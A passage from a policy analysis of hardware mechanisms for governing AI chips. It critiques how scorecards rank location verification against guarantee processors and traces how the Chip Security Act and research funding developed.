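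Readiness grades have the same problem. If someone numbered Ansari's grades from 4 for "currently deployable" down to 1 for "speculative", a system with one deployable part and one part that requires R&D would average 3, or "near-term". But if the system needs both parts, it can't be deployed until the research is done. On the companion paper's timescale, that would take 5 to 10 years instead of the 2 to 3 years that "near-term" implies.

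A total of 4.3 can be called nearly twice as good as 2.4 only if zero on the scale means no value at all.

### Counting speed twice

Retrofit feasibility and time to deployment look like separate criteria, but much of the value of a retrofit is that it saves time. Suppose a rater gives robustness three points of weight and each of the other three criteria one. The guarantee processor wins:

Location verification: (6 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 6 = 3.33

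Guarantee processor: (15 + 2 + 4 + 1) / 6 = 3.67

The rater then adds retrofit feasibility as a criterion with a weight of 1. Location verification gets a 5 because it can be added to existing chips through software, and the guarantee processor gets a 1. Location verification now scores higher overall, at 3.57 to 3.29, although the rater has added little new information.

The British Department for Communities and Local Government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) describes a useful test for double counting, in which people imagine two options that differ on only one of the suspect criteria. Here, those could be two mechanisms that would cover the same chips by the same date, one through an update and the other through new parts. An official with no preference between them has no reason to score retrofitting separately, while one who prefers the update because it causes less disruption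 should score disruption instead.

If the two criteria measure the same benefit, the manual suggests combining them. A good combined measure would be the share of relevant chips that a mechanism could cover by a particular date. That share would also show when a retrofit is worth less than it appears, for example because smugglers would refuse to install it.

### Requirements that an average can hide

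In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. That is reasonable for a mechanism that is very private but slightly expensive, though not for a treaty mechanism that the other side can easily defeat, because introducing it sooner or more cheaply would not make it work.

Anyone who needs a mechanism to withstand a particular attacker should therefore set a minimum score for robustness. If the minimum is 4, location verification, which scores 2 in the example, is excluded whatever the weights. The weighted sum also assumes that people can judge each criterion without knowing the scores on the others, and according to the older manual, a minimum helps with this too. An official asked how much speed is worth might reasonably reply that it depends on whether the mechanism works. The question is easier to answer once every remaining option is robust enough.

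Adding a minimum of 3 for speed would rule out the guarantee processor as well, leaving no acceptable mechanism, whereas a weighted average would still have ranked one first. This result is useful because the negotiator would then know to rely on inspections, accept a less ambitious agreement or wait while engineers develop something better.

Many of the mechanisms in *Beyond Training* have high readiness but low robustness. Fifteen of the 20 rely on commercial technology that is already in use, but Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that is running the AI model. Averaging readiness with robustness could make many of them look adequate against such a state.

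Minimums need justification too, because one that is higher than necessary can exclude a cheap option that would have helped. A robustness of 2 might be enough for an export-control official who only wants leads to investigate, and both mechanisms would then stay in the comparison.

### Leaving out the benefit

Like the seven common criteria, the four in the example leave out how much good a mechanism does. A sticker on every chip that reads "Do not smuggle" would score 1 for robustness because anyone could peel it off, but it could score 5 on everything else because it would be cheap, private and available immediately. With the official's weights, the sticker gets 4.2, almost as much as location verification and far more than the guarantee processor. With equal weights, it ties with location verification for first place.

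A criterion for benefit would reveal the sticker's weakness, but it must be specific enough for a study to estimate, such as "share of diverted chips detected within three months" rather than "helps enforcement". The guarantee processor would need a different measure, such as how reliably it could show that a training run had stayed below a limit. Comparing the two mechanisms makes sense only once a policymaker has decided which of these results is needed, or how much each is worth.

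The Government Analysis Function advises keeping cost out of the weighted sum of the other criteria, even when estimates are rough. A policymaker can then see how much extra benefit a more expensive option offers and decide whether it is worth the extra money. For British public spending, officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to narrow down a long list of options, and must then assess the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. CSET's two-stage comparison of location methods followed a similar order.

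Ranking mechanisms individually can also mislead if a government may adopt more than one. A government that followed Avellar's layered plan would need to compare combinations, because the mechanism that works best with the top-ranked one may not be the one ranked second.

### Starting from the assurance

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, argues that policymakers should first decide what assurance they want and then ask whether a hardware mechanism would provide it better than existing policy. The older British manual makes a similar point about decisions in general, citing the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who argued that starting with the options is backwards.

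Under Heim's approach, a rater has to estimate how much a mechanism would add to existing policy. Suppose inspections already catch 40% of smuggling schemes and location checks would catch 60%. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, together they catch 76%, so the location checks add 36 percentage points. If the location checks would also catch every scheme that inspections catch, they add only 20 points. Scoring the location checks at the full 60% would greatly overstate the benefit of introducing them.

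CSIS's *Trusted Chips* supports this approach. It criticises the broad goal of making chips "trusted" because the word covers aims as different as protecting military equipment and enforcing export controls. It recommends agreeing on specific objectives and making better use of existing policy tools. It also asks what degree of certainty would count as success, and suggests that 95% compliance might satisfy an export-control agency while critical defence systems might need more.

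Even a 95% compliance target is incomplete. If exporters sold a million chips abroad, 95% compliance would still allow 50,000 to be diverted. That might be acceptable if they were spread among small buyers, but not if one developer had them all. A useful target would also specify how many chips a single buyer could obtain before the policy had failed.

The main difficulty with Heim's approach is that governments may not agree on a treaty's rules for years, and chips that could enforce them would also take years to develop. This supports O'Gara and colleagues' preference for flexible tools and is a good reason to fund research before governments settle on a final goal. But researchers still need some possible goals in mind to know how strong an enclosure has to be. Heim's order is clearly better for a mechanism that a government wants to make compulsory now, since the government should already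 know what it is trying to achieve.

### What a sound scorecard would report

A sound scorecard would give most results in ordinary units, such as dollars, months or kilometres, and explain where they came from. For ping-based location verification, it might include the following:

| What to report | What this means for location verification |
|---|---|
| Goal and comparison | Diverted chips detected, beyond those that inspections would find anyway |
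| Version | Whether the chip signs its replies in software, firmware or hardware |
| Attacker and inspections | Whether a smuggler can extract the chip's key, and how often inspectors visit |
| Minimum requirements | The smallest diversion it must detect, and how quickly |
| Performance | Typical location error, false alarms per month and share of relevant chips covered by a given date |
| Privacy and control | Who sees the location data, and whether anyone can use the check to disable a chip |
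| Cost | Annual spending on servers and investigations, and who pays |
| Quality of evidence | Which figures come from tests, models or opinion, and which come from an earlier study |
| Disagreement | The range of the raters' estimates, and the reasons for large differences |

This would take more space than a row of grades, but policymakers with different priorities could all use it. They could discard the options that failed their minimum requirements, then check whether one of the remaining options was better in every respect. Many decisions might not need an overall score.

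If a policymaker still wants a ranking, the scorecard should show who chose the weights and how easily the result changes. In the invented example, suppose privacy and trust has a weight of 0.1, robustness has a weight to be chosen, and cost and speed split the remainder equally. The guarantee processor overtakes location verification once the weight on robustness passes about 0.48. The result is therefore fairly clear for someone who would choose 0.3 or 0.7, but not for someone hesitating between 0.45 and 0.5.

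The scores should be tested in the same way as the weights, especially for designs that exist only on paper. The guarantee processor deserves its 5 for robustness only if engineers can build an enclosure that works as well as they hope. If the finished product deserved only a 3, its total with the negotiator's weights would fall from 4.1 to 2.9, and location verification would rank first with 3.0. Neither would meet the minimum of 4, so even the top-ranked mechanism would be unsuitable for the negotiator.

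## Do scorecards influence which designs are promoted?

If scorecards influence decisions, the criteria they use should matter. Location verification scores better on speed, cost and retrofitting, while the guarantee processor scores better on robustness and trust between rival states. A government that relied on export-control studies would therefore probably promote location checks, and a funder that relied on treaty studies would probably back the guarantee processor.

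This is roughly what has happened. Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips, while the guarantee processor has received research funding but no legal mandate. However, the same thing could have happened if nobody in Congress had read a scorecard, because a lawmaker worried about smuggling can see without one that knowing where the chips are is useful. Better evidence of influence would be a rating that came before the decision and some sign that the decision-makers used it, such as a citation, borrowed wording or a change of plan.

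### Which came first?

| Date | Ratings and designs | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | CNAS and Kulp and colleagues publish their studies | |
| During 2024 | IAPS compares ways of locating chips and prefers pings; Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe the guarantee processor | |
| May 2025 | | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act |
| June 2025 | RAND publishes the results of its 2024 workshop | |
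| July 2025 | | A new draft of the Act offers a choice of mechanisms |
| March 2026 | | A House committee approves the Act |
| During 2026 | Avellar, Ansari and, in September, CSET publish their ratings | |
| December 2026 | | The Act nears inclusion in the annual defence bill |

Most of the ratings came too late to have inspired the Act. CSET says location verification had already "emerged as a key proposal" by the time CSET assessed the methods, so the politics probably prompted that rating. The July 2025 draft had listed several methods 14 months before CSET recommended letting companies choose their method during a test period.

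IAPS's comparison is the most likely to have had influence, because it came out before the Act and favoured the kind of check the Act would promote. RAND's experts also met a year before the Act, and some may have talked to congressional staff, but no public record shows that they did.

### How the Act changed

In early May 2025, Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted one set of rules to check that chips were where their export licences allowed and another to stop unlicensed chips from starting. The Act that he and other members introduced that month required only the location check and left stronger mechanisms for later study.

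Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, and his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) says the other mechanisms needed more time because companies plan new generations of chips years ahead. Speed and feasibility therefore affected what the Act required first. But both are obvious considerations, especially for Foster, who had designed chips himself, and Cotton's office cited no study.

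Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Within a year, the department would also have had to study protection against tampering, ways to verify workloads, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. For each one, it would have had to examine:

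- feasibility, reliability and effectiveness
- cost, including any loss of performance
- new vulnerabilities that the mechanism might introduce
- how easily someone could tamper with it, and what it would cost to do so at scale.

This is close to a scorecard written into law, and the last item is better than most published ones because it covers the cost of defeating many chips. The list leaves out retrofitting and whether other governments would trust the mechanism. Leaving out trust makes sense for an American export law, but it would put the guarantee processor at a disadvantage, since much of its appeal is that rivals might both accept it.

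Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, extended the deadline to one year. It also listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to pings. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. In June, Bill Huizenga, the Act's Republican sponsor in the House, offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. He had drafted a similar amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to the previous year's defence bill.

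The March text appears in part in Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical blog post. The main changes were:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must show | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
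| Permitted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, pings and other options | Audits, company attestations, pings and other options |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| If the study supports one | Commerce must require it within two years | Commerce may require it | Commerce may require it |

The biggest change is probably that the chip itself no longer has to do anything. If Commerce accepted audits, an exporter could comply through them without adding software to any chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them, much as the Malaysian smuggler did.

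Stronger mechanisms have also become less likely. Under the 2025 timetable, if the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have had to require, by December 2029, any stronger mechanisms it approved. Under the newer timetable, a requirement based on its first study could come as late as December 2030, or not at all. The June text no longer names workload checks or changes to how smuggled chips function among the methods to study, although Commerce could still include them.

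Every version of the Act requires the first mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law. This works like a minimum score for readiness, so a guarantee processor finished six months after that date would not qualify for the first round, however robust it was.

### An official scorecard

The June text would make Commerce carry out its own assessment before requiring anything. Within 210 days of enactment, it would have to recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American leadership in technology. It would propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The requirement would apply only to the extent that it matched the recommendations.

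This assessment would have far more influence than a think tank's, because the rule would depend on it. The choice of mechanism could depend heavily on how officials interpret the criterion of technology leadership. They might choose audits over pings if they took it to mean protecting Nvidia's foreign sales, but pings over audits if they took it to mean keeping advanced chips out of China. Commerce could also impose different mechanisms on different regions and companies, so it would not need to choose only one.

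Other clauses limit what the assessment could lead to. Under them, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. They fall short of the kill-switch ban that the Act's supporters sometimes describe, because Commerce would keep its other powers under export-control law. But they make an embedded off-switch, or a guarantee processor that enforces rules, an unlikely choice. A guarantee processor that only verified claims might count as one of the "other" methods, though few companies would volunteer to use one when an audit would be enough.

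### Where the Act stands

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but congressional leaders were preparing to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate was set to include it along with two other bills on chip exports.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the plan for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and, citing Bloomberg, that congressional leaders might release the defence bill within days. The Act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring,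 so negotiators seem to have kept the choice of methods. The Act's exact wording could still differ from the June text.

### What did supporters and opponents cite?

Supporters mostly cited smuggling:

- According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party presented the Act as a response to concerns in its own report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. That report concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips.
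- The same committee used a criminal case to argue for the Act, as the title of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act* makes clear.
- Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited Chinese "espionage, theft, and diversion" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).
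- Huizenga linked the Act to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

None of these sources relies on a comparison of mechanisms. The DeepSeek report may have convinced members that chips were reaching China, but that finding supports inspections as much as pings.

Campaigners and opponents paid more attention to the technology. Trade associations wanted years of further review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that prototypes already worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia itself had called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". The associations also wanted testing at global scale before any requirement, but the Action Fund pointed out that nobody could run that test without first deploying the system. The Action Fund had little need to cite a readiness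 grade, because a prototype is better evidence of feasibility.

The clearest use of a published scorecard was by the R Street Institute, which used CSET's cost and security findings to argue against the Act. People who reject a scorecard's conclusion can therefore still use its findings to support their own arguments.

The wording of the Act also suggests that its drafters drew on technical research. The July 2025 draft refers to "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server", and IAPS had used the term "landmark" in its 2024 work. Someone involved in the drafting had probably read that work or spoken to a person who had. The shared term doesn't prove this, because researchers who locate computers on the internet had used it for years. Either way, the drafters could have borrowed the description of the design without seeing how IAPS rated it against the alternatives.

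People can also bring ideas into politics without anyone citing a paper. Before the Act appeared, Tim Fist, a policy researcher who co-wrote CNAS's study of secure chips, told Reuters that location checks would let BIS separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that needed investigation. Reuters quoted him as an outside expert and did not report that he had advised the sponsors.

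### Would the Act look the same without them?

Smuggling cases explain the Act's timing well. The House committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the Act new urgency. Ripon Advance gives the committee vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

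A later scandal over Jensen Huang's reported relationship with a suspected Chinese spy drew more attention to chip security, according to Newsroom America. The Commerce Department then issued an interim rule on AI chips in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. No scorecard has had a comparable effect on the timing of policy.

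The nature of the problem also explains why the Act began with location. Smuggled chips are in the wrong country, so the obvious remedy is to check which country they are in. The drafters' decision to name pings rather than satellite positioning is less obvious, and technical studies probably influenced it more.

Industry lobbying is a plausible explanation for the later changes. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. The association's public letter opposing the Act came in March 2026, eight months after the July draft extended the main deadline, so any lobbying that caused that extension must have happened earlier and out of public view. China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 two weeks after the July draft, which already contained the clause about kill switches, so the summons cannot explain the clause.

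The June text contains more signs of industry influence. Commerce would have to consult companies in the supply chain and address their feedback on how the rules were working. It could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions were met. The rules would not cover companies that only manufacture chips for others. Chip companies would want changes like these, though a careful official might want some of them too.

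Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. This shows that Nvidia was willing and able to lobby on chip exports, but it is not evidence about any particular clause of the Chip Security Act.

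The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents on-site audits as a way to cover data centres with no internet connection, which pings cannot reach. A drafter could therefore have added audits to the Act to cover these data centres, to satisfy companies, or both.

There is little evidence that scorecards influenced the Act. Technical research probably helped the drafters describe pings and may have persuaded them that the method was practical, but no sponsor has publicly attributed a provision to a comparative rating. Smuggling and lobbying are enough to explain most of the Act's history.

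### What do funders reward?

The evidence of influence is much better for funding. In a 2025 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to research on catastrophic risks, planned to spend $2 million to $10 million on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Longview named the studies behind several of its choices.

Longview, a funder, cited the IAPS comparison's finding that satellite and network methods of checking location may be easy to falsify. It then made a full prototype of ping-based verification a funding priority. This method came out ahead in the comparison and is accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometres. The comparison was not Longview's only reason, since it also noted that recent US export controls already included ping times as a suggested way to show compliance.

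CNAS's classification of attackers, which it used to assess robustness, had an even more direct effect on which kinds of protection Longview wanted to fund. Longview thought ordinary companies could be checked without special hardware, and that a state openly breaking the rules could probably defeat any mechanism. It called attackers who want to cheat in secret the "sweet spot", because a good chance of detection might deter them.

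Longview's other criteria resemble those in the export-control studies. It wanted mechanisms usable within one to five years, and it preferred firmware updates and retrofits over new chip designs. For offline licensing, it strongly preferred proposals that worked with existing Nvidia hardware. It also wanted strong protection against tampering and clear privacy assurances.

Longview considered setting up a dedicated research organisation to build the guarantee processor, although speed and retrofitting alone would have counted against the design. It proposed an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working versions within two to three years. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer per year, $10 million would pay for 40 person-years, or 16 engineers for two and a half years. That might produce a prototype, but it would not pay for an AI chipmaker to develop a product.

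A funder can support a quick design and an ambitious one in the same year, so its criteria do not have to single out one design. A legislature that wants a rule within a year is less able to pursue both. The hypothesis therefore fits the Act's first deadline better than Longview's spending.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has also supported flexHEG, the wider project to develop the guarantee processor. David Dalrymple, who directed an ARIA programme on AI safety, co-wrote one of the original flexHEG reports with Petrie and Aarne in 2024. ARIA's interest therefore probably came from early involvement with the idea. Ansari graded the design as suitable for treaties but far from ready. Those grades appeared two years after the 2024 report, so they can't have prompted ARIA's interest.

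Funding can also change later ratings. Ansari's grades depend largely on whether a working prototype exists, so a grant that produces one may raise a design's grade. Campaigners can then cite the prototype to lawmakers, as the Action Fund did with the H100. A design that gets money early can therefore seem inherently more practical than one that never gets any. Location checks already had a first prototype when Longview issued its call, so Longview did not start this process, but its money could widen the gap between location checks and unfunded designs.

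### When raters have a stake

Many of the people who assess these mechanisms also design, fund or sell them:

| Person or company | Assessment | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| James Petrie | The security and feasibility of guarantee processors | Designer of the embedded off-switch, firmware licensing and the guarantee processor |
| Onni Aarne | CNAS's study of secure chips and IAPS's work on location checks | Co-designer of the guarantee processor |
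| Aidan O'Gara | A survey of mechanisms and their open problems | Worked at Longview Philanthropy |
| GeoComply | A report supporting location verification | Seller of location-verification technology |

These roles give each of them a reason to want more interest in the subject, and in GeoComply's case more customers, but do not show that the ratings are biased. Petrie and Aarne wrote that states could probably defeat today's best secure enclosures, which weakens the case of people who want to put a guarantee processor inside one. O'Gara and colleagues did not rank the mechanisms, so Longview had no ranking from them to follow.

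Simple bias is a particularly poor explanation for Aarne's work, which supports both of the designs that the hypothesis treats as rivals. A researcher who has worked on both may also know their weaknesses better than an outsider would. In such a small field, shared assumptions are a greater risk than individual bias. One such assumption is that attackers who fear detection matter most. Longview adopted that view from a study Aarne co-wrote, and its grants may now fund more research based on it.

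GeoComply's interest is more straightforward, because it sells the kind of technology that it and ASF recommend in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Documented cases support the report's account of how smugglers ship chips on to China from permitted countries. But an independent party should test whether GeoComply's methods could catch a smuggler who was trying to deceive them. CSET also favoured location checks and does not sell them, so the general recommendation is more credible than if it rested on GeoComply's report alone.

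### Do simple systems lead to stronger ones?

Even if scorecards favour quick, simple mechanisms, this might help the stronger ones, because they can share parts. Location checks and guarantee processors, for example, both depend on secret keys, verified firmware and attestation. Longview wanted to pay for attacks on these parts because both mechanisms use them. If testers found a flaw in how the H100 stores its keys, designers of both mechanisms could learn from it.

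A location scheme could also produce useful records. The June text would allow Commerce to record where exported chips are and who uses them. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep this record, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would contain part of the information inspectors need, but the Act does not apply to chips in the United States, which a rival would certainly want counted too.

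The June text would require Commerce to identify research that could make the first mechanisms more robust, and to develop incentives for companies to adopt improvements. Commerce could also recommend looser export controls for chips with better security, as CNAS had proposed. A chipmaker would then have a commercial reason to go beyond the minimum.

Foster's plans for a licensing bill support the stepping-stone argument less than they seem to, because he already wanted licensing in May 2025, before the location requirement existed. His plans show only that a modest law need not end a sponsor's interest in a stronger one.

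The opposite worry is that an easy mechanism takes the place of a better one. Companies might do the minimum and then argue against paying for a second system, and lawmakers who had voted for "chip security" might consider the problem solved. Letting companies choose how to comply makes this more likely, because a company that chose audits would gain experience in counting chips but not in securing them.

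The Act's history gives some support to this worry, since the requirement for stronger mechanisms became optional as the Act progressed. But that happened before anyone had introduced a compulsory location scheme, so the success of location checks cannot have caused it. The sponsors may have dropped the more controversial parts to get the rest passed. Longview offered money for both kinds of design, so its funding shows no displacement either.

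Early location checks could further damage the trust a treaty would need. Chow reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July 2026 and accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. If China's first experience of chip governance is an American system for catching chips on their way to China, its officials may be more suspicious of a guarantee processor, even one with an open design.

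The experience engineers gained might not transfer well either. Engineers who ran landmark servers for BIS would learn about keys, firmware and false alarms, but much less about sharing control of a chip between two governments, which a guarantee processor under a treaty would require.
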